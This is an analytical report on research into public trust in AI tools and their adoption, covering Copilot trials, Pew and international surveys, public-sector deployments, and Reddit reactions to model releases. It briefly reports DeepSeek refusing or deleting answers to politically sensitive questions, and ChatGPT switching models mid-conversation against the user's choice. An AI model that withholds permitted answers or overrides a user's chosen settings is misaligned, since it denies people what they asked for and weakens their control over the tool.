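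The students filled in a questionnaire at the start of an 80-minute class. Their instructor explained how language models work, demonstrated Copilot and pointed out some of its mistakes. The students then used Copilot for 13 minutes on a small task and answered the questionnaire again at the end of the class. They answered it a third time after spending 10 days using Copilot to add a feature to a program of about 23,500 lines.

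After the class, 49% of the students said they trusted Copilot more and 17% said they trusted it less. After using it further in the project, 39% said they trusted it more than they had at the start of the project and 37% said they trusted it less. Of the students whose trust had gone up in class, 40% said it went down during the project.

The questionnaire scores changed much less than these answers suggest. Agreement with "Overall, I trust GitHub Copilot" went from 2.96 to 3.08 to 3.15 on a five-point scale, and the changes were not statistically significant. Agreement with "I trust GitHub Copilot's output" fell during the class, from 3.18 to 3.06, even though nearly half the students said their trust had risen. That fall was not significant either, but the mismatch is a reason to be wary of people's own reports of how their trust has changed, including those from JD Power's riders.

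The clearest change was in the students' confidence that they understood Copilot well enough to predict what it would do. Their average agreement with a statement to that effect rose from 2.59 to 3.58 during the class. Among students whose trust rose in class, about a quarter mentioned Copilot's incorrect code when explaining why. After the project, 57% of those whose trust had risen cited correct code, while 54% of those whose trust had fallen cited incorrect code. All the students had been given the same assignment, so they seem to have been judging Copilot by what it had done for them.

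Shah and colleagues had no control group, so they could not separate the effect of using Copilot from the effect of being taught about it. A company's new customers may not react like students whose instructor has just shown them where the product goes wrong.

*AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (Hümmer, Durner and colleagues, 2026) surveyed students and staff at a German institute of technology three times over six months. The share who used AI daily rose from 52% to 96%. On an eight-point scale, the average rating of AI's reliability rose from 4.1 to 5.0, then stayed about level at 4.9. Confidence that AI kept data safe fell from 5.9 to 5.5 and then 4.9. If these changes are real, people came to trust AI's answers more and its handling of their data less, which a single question about "trust in AI" would not have shown.

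The samples are too small to show that either trend is real. Hümmer and colleagues had 21 participants in the first round, 36 in the second and 23 in the third, and ran no tests of statistical significance. People also joined and left between rounds, and the proportion of students rose from 43% to 61%. Either trend could therefore have come from new arrivals with different opinions rather than from individuals changing their minds.

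### Giving people access at random

Random assignment removes the selection problem because chance decides who gets the tool, so the two groups should start out with similar attitudes. *Dear Diary* (Butler, Suh and colleagues, 2024) describes such a trial with engineers at a large software company. Three of the four researchers worked at Microsoft, which owns GitHub, the maker of Copilot.

One study randomly assigned engineers with little or no experience of Copilot either to use it for three weeks or to work without AI coding tools. The groups were balanced by gender and by how much people already liked and trusted such tools. Everyone answered the same questions before and after. Another group, who already used Copilot, kept using it.

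Engineers who were given Copilot came to like AI coding tools more, but their trust in the tools did not change significantly. On a five-point scale, agreement with "I like using AI coding tools" rose from 2.72 to 3.61, and agreement that the tools were useful rose from 2.93 to 3.51. Their belief that the tools generate correct code rose from 2.71 to 3.0, which narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

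The survey at the start of the trial had similar results. Among engineers who had used Copilot, 86% thought AI coding tools were useful, compared with 44% of those who hadn't. Yet only about 20% of each group trusted the code the tools produced. This makes it hard to generalize from the robotaxi surveys to all AI. Engineers notice Copilot's mistakes in their everyday work, whereas most robotaxi passengers arrive without incident. People can evidently enjoy a tool and want to keep it while expecting it to make mistakes. One engineer in the trial wrote that some of Copilot's suggestions "led me down the wrong path" but were still good for finding another way to think about a problem.

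The trial by Butler and colleagues could have missed a modest rise in trust, because only 35 of the people analysed were newly given Copilot and only 29 were in the control group. It also lasted only three weeks, and many of the engineers spent much of that time in meetings or on other work. The researchers tested whether each group's attitudes had changed since the start, but they did not report a direct test of whether one group's attitudes had changed more than the other's, which is the comparison that random assignment makes possible.

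The study also had a selection problem. About a quarter of the engineers told to use AI never did, and about a quarter of those told not to use it did anyway. Butler and colleagues excluded both groups. Engineers who ignored a new tool for three weeks may have been the ones who expected least from it, so excluding them would tend to make the remaining engineers look more favourable to AI. That makes it more striking that trust still didn't clearly rise.

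The trial also did not vary how good the tool was, so it could not show whether people trust a better tool more. Companies that stage their releases could run a similar trial cheaply. When a limited preview has more applicants than places, the company could choose among them by lottery, then ask both the winners and those still waiting how much they trust the product. Both groups would have wanted access, so enthusiasm could not explain a difference between them. The result would apply only to people keen enough to join the queue.

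### Can falling trust be a good sign?

A company that wants adoption may be disappointed if its users become more sceptical, but the users may be better off because their trust may now be closer to the tool's actual accuracy. If an AI tool is right 70% of the time, a user who lowers their estimate of its accuracy from 90% to 75% over a month has a more accurate view. A user whose estimate drops from 90% to 40% has gone from trusting the tool too much to trusting it too little.

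Average trust can stay the same even as individual users learn how accurate a tool is. Suppose a tool is right 70% of the time. If one user starts out believing it is right 90% of the time and another believes 50%, and experience brings both to 70%, both beliefs are now correct but the average hasn't changed. The split among Shah and colleagues' students and the flat result in Butler and colleagues' trial could come from this kind of convergence, or from people learning very little. To find out which, researchers would have to record how accurate the tool was for each person, and neither study did.

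The fall in trust in the Stack Overflow survey is similarly ambiguous. Some of it probably reflects what programmers learned from using the tools. In 2025, 45% of respondents complained of AI solutions that are "almost right, but not quite", and 66% said they were spending more time fixing such code. But AI tools became better at programming between 2024 and 2025, so if trust had been about right in 2024, it should have gone up. Either programmers had trusted the tools too much before, or they had begun to give them harder work, or they were reacting too strongly to their frustrations. The survey has no measure of accuracy that would help decide between these explanations.

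What people say they would rely on AI to do shows better signs of calibration. On average, Shah and colleagues' students continued to disagree with the statement that they believed Copilot's output even when they didn't know for certain that it was correct. In Stack Overflow's 2026 survey, 67% of those developing with AI used it to write code in areas they already knew, where they can best spot errors, and only 20% used it to deploy, run or troubleshoot live systems. Among JD Power's respondents, 54% had high trust in a self-driving vehicle to collect food, but only 31% had high trust in one to transport children. It is sensible to ask for more evidence before trusting the car with a child, because a crash would do far more harm, even though it would be no more likely.

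Hümmer and colleagues did measure accuracy, using four mathematical problems of increasing difficulty. Participants' accuracy fell from 95% on the easiest problem to 48% on the hardest, where their confidence that the solution was correct exceeded their accuracy by about 35 percentage points. The samples were again tiny, and only participants who had used ChatGPT rated its solutions. But nearly all the participants were by then using AI every day, and they still could not reliably tell when an answer to a difficult problem was wrong.

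Experience is also a poor guide when failures are rare and serious. A programmer may see several mistakes in a day, enough to estimate roughly how often the tool goes wrong. But a person who has taken 100 robotaxi rides without an accident can rule out, with 95% confidence, only an accident rate above about 3 in 100 rides, and a rate that high would be intolerable. Riders may still be right to feel comfortable, but the evidence for that has to come from safety records covering millions of miles, far more than any passenger could ride.

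## Does adoption depend on trust?

The last step in the argument for early release is that people will use a product more if they trust it. Americans have taken up chatbots quickly despite widespread unease about AI, so people don't need a favourable view of AI in general to try it. In China and in a survey of 47 countries, researchers have found that people who trust AI more also use it more, but the results don't establish which comes first. The question is harder still for organisations, because the person who chooses an AI tool is often not the one who uses it, and the tool may affect a third person.

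### Chatbot use and worry in the United States

*Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reported a February 2026 Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults. It found that 49% used chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Copilot, up from 33% in 2024, and 24% used one every day. Yet 40% expected AI's effect on society over the next 20 years to be negative, while only 16% expected it to be positive. Most (63%) said AI was advancing too quickly, and 2% said too slowly. About six in ten lacked confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly, and 67% had little or no confidence in the government to regulate it effectively.

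The rise from 33% to 49% is approximate because Pew changed its question. In 2024 it asked people who had heard at least a little about chatbots whether they had "ever used" one. In 2026 it reported how many people "ever use" one. Somebody who had tried ChatGPT once and given up would have counted as a user in 2024 but might not in 2026, which would hide some of the growth. The 2024 filter could have exaggerated the growth by leaving out people who had used a chatbot without knowing the word. Pew's figures for ChatGPT also suggest that use grew, as the share who had used it rose from 18% in 2023 to 34% in 2025 with no change of wording.

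Pew has also asked Americans since 2021 whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited. McClain and Park (2026), in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, gave the results up to June 2026, which appear here beside the ChatGPT figures:

| Year | More concerned than excited, all adults | More concerned than excited, under 30 | ChatGPT users, all adults |
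|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% | 31% | – |
| 2022 | 38% | 29% | – |
| 2023 | 52% | 42% | 18% |
| 2024 | 51% | 39% | 23% |
| 2025 | 50% | 47% | 34% |
| 2026 | 52% | 55% | 44% (new wording) |

Almost all of the overall rise in concern came between 2022 and 2023. After that, ChatGPT use more than doubled while concern barely changed. If people had been waiting to feel better about AI before using it, concern should have fallen. Young adults fit that explanation even less well. In the February survey, 66% of under-30s used chatbots, compared with 23% of people aged 65 and over, but under-30s were also the most likely to expect AI to harm society.

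National averages don't show exactly how many chatbot users worry about the pace of AI, but they do put a lower limit on the number. If 49% of adults use chatbots and 63% think AI is advancing too quickly, at least 12% of adults must do both, which is about a quarter of chatbot users. The overlap would be that small only if every non-user thought AI was advancing too quickly.

People can worry about AI and still trust a chatbot, however. McClain and Park found that 71% of adults expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024. A translator might fear for her job because she has found that a chatbot translates well. Pew's results show that many people use chatbots while doubting the industry and its effect on society, but not that people use chatbots for tasks they don't trust them to do.

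### Why some people don't use chatbots

Half of American adults never use chatbots, and greater trust might win some of them over. In Gottfried and colleagues' *Why don’t people use chatbots?* (2026), Pew asked these non-users how much each of five possible reasons mattered. Lack of interest was a major reason for 60%, concern about how their personal information would be used for 54%, and distrust of the answers' accuracy for 45%. Only 29% said that not knowing how to use a chatbot was a major reason, and 3% said that fear of what others would think was. About three-quarters said distrust of accuracy was at least a minor reason.

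Distrust therefore seems to keep some people away, but it is hard to say how many. Respondents could choose several reasons, so some who doubted a chatbot's accuracy may also have had no use for one, and would not start using it just because the doubt was gone. Distrust can also cause a lack of interest, because few people want a tool they expect to mislead them.

Inflection AI's *Taking no seriously* describes a survey of 101 people who had not been using chatbots. When the company asked them to explain why in their own words, by far the most common answer was that they had no use for one. Moments later, it showed them 25 possible reasons, and they agreed with many of them. The list itself may have prompted some of those answers, the sample was small, and Inflection makes AI products. Still, the contrast suggests that many non-users have doubts about AI that don't come to mind first when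 they explain why they don't use chatbots.

Two-thirds of the non-users in Pew's survey said they were unlikely to start within a year, and only 5% thought it very or extremely likely. Trust could matter more to this group than it did to people who have already started, since those least bothered by the risks probably started first. But a company hoping to reach them with better safeguards would also have to give them something they want to do with a chatbot.

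### Where trust and use go together

*Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study to find a link between trust and use. The University of Melbourne and the accounting and consulting firm KPMG, which helped to fund the study, surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. The survey measured trust as willingness to rely on an AI system's output or to share information with it, which is close to the definition used here. The correlation between trust and use was 0.48, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Differences in trust therefore statistically account for about 23% of the variation in use (0.48 squared), which is substantial for an attitude survey but leaves most of the variation unexplained.

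Many people used AI without being willing to trust it. Overall, 66% used AI regularly and 46% were willing to trust it, so at least 20% of people, or three in ten regular users, used it regularly but were unwilling or unsure about trusting it. Part of the gap arises because the 46% combines answers about AI in general, generative AI, AI in healthcare and AI in human resources. A person can use ChatGPT every week while objecting to software that screens job applicants. But willingness to trust generative AI alone was slightly lower, at 44%.

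A smaller study, *Public trust in generative artificial intelligence in China* (Lai, Ran and colleagues, 2026), also found that people who trusted AI more used it more. It surveyed 934 adults in December 2025. After adjusting for age, education, employment and other differences, people one standard deviation higher in trust were, on average, 0.31 standard deviations higher in how often they used AI and 0.18 standard deviations higher in how many different ways they used it. The respondents came from an online panel, their average age was 29, and two-thirds had at least a bachelor's degree, so they do not represent China as a whole.

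The Chinese result is also partly about usefulness. Lai and colleagues asked people whether AI tools understood their needs and gave responses that met them, and counted agreement as trust. People who find a chatbot useful will agree and will also use it more, whether or not they would depend on it when a mistake could hurt them. The researchers also asked whether people would trust AI more if it explained itself or gave its sources. When they analysed the parts of the questionnaire together, people who scored higher on those questions used AI less often and in fewer ways. These people may have been more cautious users, whose trust depended on evidence that AI tools did not always provide.

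### Which comes first?

These correlations don't show that trust leads people to use AI. Using AI could instead lead people to trust it, though the GitHub Copilot trial found no clear effect of use on trust. Or, as with the robotaxi riders, enthusiasm for new technology or some other common cause could raise both trust and use.

Gillespie and colleagues' results contain signs that trust and use have common causes. People who thought existing laws were adequate to make AI safe also used AI more. This correlation (0.45) was almost as strong as the one between trust and use, yet few people can have started using ChatGPT because they were satisfied with the law. More likely, people who feel positive about AI answer many questions about it positively. In emerging economies, 57% of people trusted AI and 80% used it regularly, compared with 39% and 58% in advanced economies. Their *Key findings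 on public attitudes towards AI* (2025) suggests that AI may benefit people in emerging economies relatively more, which could encourage both trust and use.

The researchers also estimated how much each factor contributed to how often employees used AI at work, with the others held constant. The coefficient was 0.46 for AI literacy (how well people thought they understood AI and could use it), 0.23 for support from the employer, such as a strategy and training, 0.09 for benefits to performance, and only 0.05 for trust. These figures suggest that employers could increase AI use more by teaching staff how to use it than by persuading them to trust it.

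But the coefficient for trust could be misleadingly small. If trusting AI leads an employee to take a course, and the course leads her to use AI more often, the analysis would attribute that effect to literacy. The coefficient for literacy could also be too large, because people learn about AI by using it. All the answers came from a single survey, so statistical adjustment can't establish the order of events.

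Rising trust cannot explain why use of AI at work grew between 2022 and 2024 in the 17 countries that Gillespie and colleagues surveyed in both years. Over that period, the share of people willing to rely on AI fell from 52% to 43%, while the share who worried about it rose from 49% to 62%. Use also grew among the programmers in Stack Overflow's surveys. Trust may still have affected who used AI, since people who trusted it in 2024 could have been more likely to use it than their sceptical colleagues.

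A proper test would change people's trust without changing the product. Researchers could randomly choose half of a chatbot's new users to read an independent report on its safety, then record how much everyone used it over the following months. If the readers trusted the chatbot more but used it no more than the others, trust would seem to have little effect on adoption, at least for that product.

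### Other reasons to use AI

Usefulness is the most obvious alternative to trust as an explanation for adoption. In Pew's February survey, 30% of American adults said chatbots helped their productivity and 5% said they hurt it. Since 49% used chatbots, about six in ten users felt more productive. Usefulness overlaps with trust, because nobody would keep using a search tool they believed was always wrong. But many tasks don't require much accuracy, such as suggesting ten titles for a manager's talk, where only one has to be good.

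Price also affects adoption. Gillespie and colleagues found that most employees who used AI at work used free public tools instead of tools from their employer. Among students who used AI for their studies, 89% used free tools and 12% used paid ones. Trying a free tool takes a few minutes, so a person can start with almost no trust. Sometimes the main risk falls on someone other than the user. Nearly half of employees admitted putting company information, such as sales figures or customer details, into public AI tools, and a leak would hurt the employer and its customers most.

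Lai and colleagues point out that people may also use a technology because it is convenient, their organisation requires it, switching would be difficult or they have no workable alternative. Employees can feel pressure to use a technology even when their employer doesn't require it. In Gillespie and colleagues' survey, half of employees felt they would be left behind if they didn't use AI, and 43% had at least sometimes felt unable to finish their work without it.

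Companies can also put AI where people will encounter it without looking for it. Gottfried and colleagues found that 60% of American adults read the AI summaries at the top of search results, a larger share than used chatbots. Many people don't know that they are using AI. In the 47-country survey, 90% of people used social media, and 47% were unaware that it relied on AI. Trust in AI can't have led these people to adopt it, although they may have trusted the company that provided it.

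Greater awareness probably also accounts for some of the growth in chatbot use, since trust in a product can't matter until people know it exists. Pew's full report, also by Gottfried and colleagues, found that about nine in ten American adults had heard at least a little about chatbots by February 2026, up from about seven in ten in August 2024.

### Starting, continuing and relying on AI for important tasks

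Trust probably matters least when someone first tries a chatbot. The product is often free, the question is often trivial and the person can ignore the answer. Continued use is a stricter test of trust, because by then the user has seen some of the mistakes. About half of chatbot users in Pew's survey used one daily, but a single survey can't show how many others tried a chatbot and gave up, or why.

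People become more selective about using AI when a mistake would matter. Lai and colleagues analysed interviews with 68 students and teachers at a Chinese high school. Participants were generally relaxed about using AI for drafts, entertainment and exploratory learning, but wary of it for news, public facts and specialist knowledge. One used AI drafts for unimportant work but checked specialist answers against academic sources. Another trusted AI for practical help at work but not for news. All the participants were adopters in some sense, so asking only whether they used AI would have missed these differences.

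Even so, some people use chatbots for serious matters. One in five American adults in Pew's survey used them to get medical advice, and one in ten for emotional support. These figures don't measure how much users relied on the answers. Under medical advice, Pew counted a patient who asks what to discuss with her doctor the same as one who changes her dose because of the answer, though the second takes a much greater risk.

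Trust may affect how people use AI more than whether they use it. In Gillespie and colleagues' analysis of employees, those who trusted AI more were less likely to engage with it critically, which includes checking the accuracy of its output and considering the tool's limitations (coefficient −0.24). This too is a correlation, but it was much stronger than the one between trust and frequency of use. A company that raised trust might therefore gain few extra users, while its existing users might check the AI's output less.

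### Trials of Copilot in government

An organisation that adopts an AI tool decides for people who may feel differently about it. Governments have run some of the largest trials with Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into Microsoft's office software and separate from the coding tool GitHub Copilot. Most of what they published is about use and satisfaction.

The UK trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot ran from 30 September to 31 December 2024 and involved 20,000 government employees. The Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025) describes the trial as part of an effort to drive AI adoption across the public sector, and says the service collected data on adoption rates and usage. A ministerial statement to the UK Parliament, *AI in Government* (2025), said the trial aimed partly to find out whether AI could make staff more satisfied at work and reduce the effort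 their tasks took. According to IDM's *UK Government Trial finds Copilot is a timesaver*, staff saved an average of 26 minutes a day and rated their satisfaction at 7.7 out of 10. About 82% would not want to go back to working without Copilot.

These figures are good evidence that civil servants liked Copilot, but none of them measures trust. The engineers in Butler and colleagues' trial came to like GitHub Copilot without clearly trusting it more. The 82% figure also measures what staff wanted, not whether their departments later bought more licences, which would depend on the price and other uses for the money.

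One department's part of the trial shows how selection can affect such results. Thomas and Woolgar (2025) explain in *Discover DBT's M365 Copilot evaluation report* that the Department for Business and Trade wanted to learn what staff used Copilot for, whether it saved them time and how satisfied they were. The department gave about 70% of its 1,000 licences to volunteers and the rest to staff it chose at random (Department for Business and Trade, 2025). Volunteers can't show whether trust leads to adoption, because they had already decided to try the tool.

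The randomly chosen staff offered a better opportunity to test this. A department could ask such staff how much they trust an AI tool before they receive it, then count how often they open it over the next three months. If those with little initial trust used it as much as the others, initial trust would not seem to matter much. If they never opened it, trust would at least predict adoption, though enthusiasm for technology could still explain both the trust and the use.

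The Australian government gave a different reason for its trial. According to its *Evaluation of the whole-of-government trial of Copilot for Microsoft 365* (2024), generative AI had become available to millions of people, and the public service had to respond quickly so that staff could experiment with it safely. The government chose Copilot partly because it could be deployed quickly and seamlessly. That criterion favours products that fit the software an organisation already has, so a rival could lose even if staff trusted it more. The government meant the trial to provide experience before it settled its view of the technology, so it adopted Copilot, at least on a trial basis, without waiting for trust.

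### Public views of an AI note-taker in social care

Some AI tools affect people who neither choose nor operate them. Magic Notes, made by the British company Beam, records a social worker's meeting with a client, transcribes it and drafts a summary, which the social worker must check. In September and October 2025, the innovation foundation Nesta held 18 discussion sessions about the tool with 137 people, 36 of whom were receiving social care. Participants learned about AI and Magic Notes, discussed the tool's benefits and risks, and voted on whether and how social workers should use it.

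Nesta's *How does the public feel about social workers using AI?* reports that 83% of the general public group felt positive about the tool afterwards and 74% thought its benefits outweighed its risks. The share of participants who trusted public sector organisations to use AI responsibly rose from 46% at the start to 58% by the end, a net gain of about 16 people among the 136 who answered.

This result offers some support for the idea that careful release builds trust. Beam had tested Magic Notes in pilots, where 93% of social workers valued it and wanted to keep using it. Nesta found that these pilot results were a key factor when participants, who had never used the product, weighed its benefits and risks. Participants also wanted safeguards, and 89% chose human oversight as one of the most important. But several groups worried that overworked social workers would stop checking the summaries.

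The panel is weaker evidence about adoption. The increase was in trust in public bodies, and it followed several kinds of information and discussion, any of which could have caused it. The panel had no comparison group. Nesta asked the second question at the end of the process, so the gain may not have lasted. Nesta also has an interest in the result, because it hopes its process will become a standard for judging public sector AI.

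More than 100 councils were already piloting Magic Notes when Nesta convened the public panel, and several groups said the discussion should have come first. A national poll suggests that the public would have been hard to win over. *Public trust in AI for public services remains low, survey warns* (Horton, 2025) reported that only 29% of UK adults were comfortable with AI in social care and 40% trusted the public sector to use AI responsibly. The poll, which Nesta says covered 2,050 adults, also found that 41% considered AI dangerous and thought the public sector should not use it.

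Kathy Peach, who directs the Nesta centre that ran the panel, told Horton that the government's plans for AI were "bound to fail" without public support. Magic Notes spread without that support, though she may prove right in the long run. Beam launched the tool in 2023, at first for its own caseworkers. Social Enterprise UK later reported that it had reached 65,000 practitioners in more than 200 organisations, including health services and central government. That figure covers more kinds of organisation than Nesta's count of councils, so it doesn't show how much use grew after the panel, or that the panel caused any growth.

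Public distrust can still limit how often Magic Notes is used, even if a council buys a licence for every social worker. Social workers are supposed to ask for consent, and clients who distrust the tool can refuse to be recorded.

### When the people affected can't refuse

Debtors can't opt out of automated debt collection. Revenue NSW, which collects taxes and fines for the Australian state of New South Wales, can order a bank to hand over money from a debtor's account. *How to Demonstrate Trustworthy Use of AI in Public Services* (Smith, Gillespie and colleagues, 2026) describes how the agency automated these orders, which rose from 6,905 in 2010 to 1.6 million in 2018. Only 2% of the orders succeeded, and the system took no account of whether a debtor was vulnerable. Complaints surged, but the agency was able to expand the system for years, even though many of the people affected had good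 reason to distrust it.

In 2018 the agency introduced an AI tool to identify people likely to be vulnerable and exempt them from automatic orders. The tool compares debtors with people already known to be vulnerable, using more than 20 attributes, such as age, the amount owed and the type of offence. A caseworker then contacts those it flags and decides whether to offer an alternative to payment. Officials and regulators widely accepted the tool, and in 2021 the state government presented it as an example of trustworthy AI.

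Smith and colleagues attribute this acceptance to six practices, including being honest about the system, testing it rigorously, keeping human discretion over decisions and working early to get agreement among the people with authority over the project. They chose the case because it had gone well, so it can't show how often the same practices fail. The agency made other changes around the same time, such as protecting a minimum balance in debtors' accounts, and these may have reduced complaints as much as the AI tool did.

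The trust of ministers, regulators and its own staff mattered most to the agency, because they could fund the tool, block it or decline to use it. Debtors had influence mainly through others. Their complaints about the earlier system helped bring in the state ombudsman, who concluded after an inquiry that issuing the orders with no human judgement was unlawful.

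## How do users react when a new version is released?

Users have welcomed some new AI models and protested against others, including some that the same company released within months of each other. The broadest evidence comes from *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou, 2026), which compared what people wrote on Reddit before and after 35 releases. The study linked the most hostile receptions to overloaded servers and the loss of a familiar model, and the warmest to a coding tool that Anthropic had just opened to everyone. These results help explain why launches go badly, but provide much less evidence about whether staged release would prevent it.

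### Measuring reactions on Reddit

The researchers collected 668,063 posts from 20 Reddit forums about AI, dated between October 2022 and December 2025. They used a language model to identify which AI models each post mentioned and to classify the writer's attitude as positive, neutral or negative. For each release, they compared posts from equal periods before and after the launch, using only posts that mentioned a single model. The periods were 46 days for OpenAI, 55 for Anthropic and 25 for the Chinese company DeepSeek, because some companies release models more often than others.

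The table gives the change in the share of posts that were positive or negative, in percentage points.

| Release | Posts before | Posts after | Change in positive | Change in negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 2,264 | 3,879 | −1.8 | +1.6 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 119 | 2,253 | −8.1 | +16.0 |
| Claude 4 (Anthropic) | 1,058 | 3,128 | +5.3 | −10.5 |
| Claude 4.1 (Anthropic) | 3,371 | 2,695 | −0.5 | +6.4 |
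| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 7,588 | 9,106 | −3.5 | +10.3 |
| GPT-5.1 (OpenAI) | 5,149 | 4,909 | +3.1 | −4.3 |

Of these six, only the GPT-4o result could easily be due to chance. The mood on Reddit changed by a statistically significant amount after 17 of all 35 releases. After the other 18, it stayed roughly the same or there were too few posts to tell. Negative posts about OpenAI's models had been increasing for years, but by only about 0.12 points a week, which would explain less than one point of the rise after GPT-5.

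The classifier agreed with the majority of three human readers on 82% of 150 test posts. Its most common mistake was to see an opinion in a neutral post, which matters less for a before-and-after comparison if it made that mistake equally often in both periods. Different people may have posted in each period, which is a bigger problem. Even if everyone who wrote about DeepSeek before R1 had posted again afterwards, they would have written only about one in twenty of the later posts. The 16-point rise is therefore mostly a comparison between a few early followers and many newcomers. After Claude 4, the negative share fell but posts nearly tripled, so the number of negative posts almost certainly rose.

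Reddit users also tend to be more technically minded than the public, and a positive post doesn't necessarily express trust. A programmer can praise DeepSeek's engineers and still refuse to give the company any data. Rahimzadeh and colleagues tracked a topic called "Trust & Reliability", but it covers only posts about errors, inconsistencies or downtime that reduced trust, so it would miss people whose trust is growing.

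Other events in the same weeks as a launch can make a model look unpopular. The researchers traced most of the anger around Claude 4.1 to a performance bug in late August 2025 and to new weekly usage limits, which Anthropic had announced before the release and imposed after it. They also did not compare release strategies. Sorting the 35 launches into staged and unstaged ones would not isolate the effect of staging, because the models also differed in quality, price and maker, and 35 launches are too few to separate these factors.

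### Features that people could see but not use

When OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024, it showed the model holding a spoken conversation, handling interruptions and responding to what a camera saw. Many of these features were unavailable or limited at first. Posts about a gap between expectations and reality rose by 19.4 points, the largest rise in any topic in the Delft data. One subscriber had been asking the model every day whether it could use the camera, and the answer was always no. Overall sentiment barely changed because many people were both excited and impatient.

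This case bears on staging because OpenAI held back features. But the posters kept coming back to the demonstration, and OpenAI could have kept the same schedule while showing only what people could already use. Rahimzadeh and colleagues recommend that companies match their announcements to what is available. This advice about communication seems sound, though the study has no comparable launch in which a company held back features without advertising them.

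The disappointment did not hurt sales in the short run. Ariel (2024), in *GPT-4o Reversed the Trend for OpenAI*, estimated that downloads of ChatGPT's mobile app rose from 13.9 million in April to 18.7 million in May, the app's best month for revenue up to then. Appfigures (2024), the app-data firm behind the estimates, estimated that revenue rose 22% on the day of the announcement and attributed the surge to OpenAI not making GPT-4o free in the app. Some new subscribers were presumably paying for features they would have to wait for. These figures don't cover how many of them stayed, which would be a better test of the demonstration.

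### More users than the servers could handle

DeepSeek R1 had the worst reception in the study, partly because so many people wanted to use it. On 27 January 2025, the week after the launch, DeepSeek's assistant became the top-rated free app in Apple's American store. Reuters (2025) reported that the website suffered outages the same day and that the company limited registrations, citing a cyberattack. Ning (2025) reported in *DeepSeek Halts API Service* that by 7 February the company had stopped taking new payments for its API because it was short of servers. Reddit users admired the model's ability and price but complained of constant errors.

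Sentiment toward DeepSeek fell as adoption rose, partly because demand exceeded capacity and users couldn't log in. Admitting users in batches would have prevented this, but so would buying more servers, which makes the login complaints weak evidence that staged release earns trust. DeepSeek eventually restricted access as an emergency measure, after people had already encountered the errors. Admitting users in batches would also not have addressed complaints that the model refused politically sensitive questions or deleted its answers to them.

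### From limited preview to general release

The Delft study comes closest to testing staged release in the case of Claude 4. Anthropic first offered Claude Code, a tool that uses its models to write and edit software, as a research preview with a waiting list, then opened it to the public alongside Claude 4 in May 2025. Posts about coding and automation increased, and complaints about unreliable behaviour became a smaller share of the discussion. The researchers attribute this to a good fit between the model, the tool and the work people wanted to do.

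In one sample of posts, mentions of Claude Code rose from 13 in 100 posts before the launch to 64 in 100 afterwards. The contrast is somewhat exaggerated, because the sample drew its earlier posts from shrinking topics and its later ones from growing topics. Users had also been complaining before the launch about the previous model and a new, expensive subscription plan, so some of the improvement in mood may only mean that they stopped complaining.

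The preview may have helped Anthropic fix the tool before most people saw it, but the study doesn't show what the company learned or changed. A new model also came out the same day, which may have affected people's reactions. And those who had been on a waiting list might just have been glad the wait was over, in which case their good mood reflects a drawback of staging as much as a benefit.

Anthropic said that use of Claude Code grew more than tenfold in the three months after its full launch, and that revenue was running at over $500 million a year. By February 2026 that rate had passed $2.5 billion, according to a company statement quoted by Willison (2026). The angry posts after Claude 4.1 evidently did not stop this growth. Programmers may have kept using a tool they were complaining about, as they did in Stack Overflow's surveys, or new customers may have outnumbered those who left.

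### Taking a familiar model away

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o and several other models. Platformer's *My dinner with Altman* called the result the largest user backlash in the company's history. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told reporters that the company had expected almost everyone to be happy with an upgrade. According to Futurism, he also said that OpenAI had learned from changing ChatGPT "for hundreds of millions of people in one day".

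OpenAI had staged this release to some extent. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe GPT-5 as "slowly rolling out" to consumers, with large organisations and universities to follow. But OpenAI withdrew the old models abruptly. If users lose the old model when they gain the new one and can't go back, a slower rollout just spreads the same loss over more days.

The GPT-5 release had other problems besides the forced replacement of GPT-4o. According to The Decoder, Altman said a fault in the software that chose which version of GPT-5 should answer made the model seem "way dumber" for part of a day. Heavy traffic also made the service unstable. On Reddit, posts about declining performance rose by 9.3 points and posts about unmet expectations of the new model by 8.8, compared with 6.8 for posts about frustration at removed features. OpenAI might therefore have faced a lot of anger even if it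 had kept GPT-4o available.

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Huiqian Lai, 2026) looked more closely at the #Keep4o protest on X. Lai and a second coder read 1,482 English-language posts from 381 accounts, written between 6 and 14 August. About 13% of the posts described depending on GPT-4o for work or other practical tasks, and about 27% expressed an emotional bond with it, including 6% that did both. One person had used the model as a partner in a creative business, while others mourned it as a friend, sometimes by name.

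Lai then examined which posts demanded rights, such as a right to choose one's model. Of the posts that used coercive words like "forced" or "imposed", 52% made such demands, compared with 15% of posts that said little or nothing about lost choice. Expressions of grief were no more common in the coercive group. Lai infers that the removal of choice turned private disappointment into a political complaint. This is plausible, but the coercive group had only 31 posts, and people who tend to write about rights may also tend to use words like "forced".

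If Lai is right, a limited preview may help mainly because people choose to join it. Lai cites earlier research on software in which people resisted optional changes less than compulsory ones. A company could also get that benefit by offering the new version to everyone and keeping the old one available for a while.

### What OpenAI did next

Within about a day, Altman agreed to give paying customers GPT-4o again. Ticong (2025) reported in *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations* that he also promised higher usage limits and a warmer tone. OpenAI soon put GPT-4o back in the standard menu for all paying customers, and Altman pledged "plenty of notice" if OpenAI ever removed it again, according to VentureBeat.

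OpenAI (2026) later said that the complaints had directly shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which let users adjust ChatGPT's warmth and enthusiasm. This matches the company's description of iterative deployment. Users received GPT-5.1 better than GPT-5, but Rahimzadeh and colleagues call this a partial recovery, with fewer furious posts but little enthusiasm. The share of negative posts fell by less than half as much as it had risen after GPT-5. The improvement is hard to credit to the new model alone, because users had fresh cause for complaint in the weeks before its release. In late September, OpenAI had confirmed that ChatGPT sometimes switched models in the middle of sensitive conversations, regardless of which model the user had picked.

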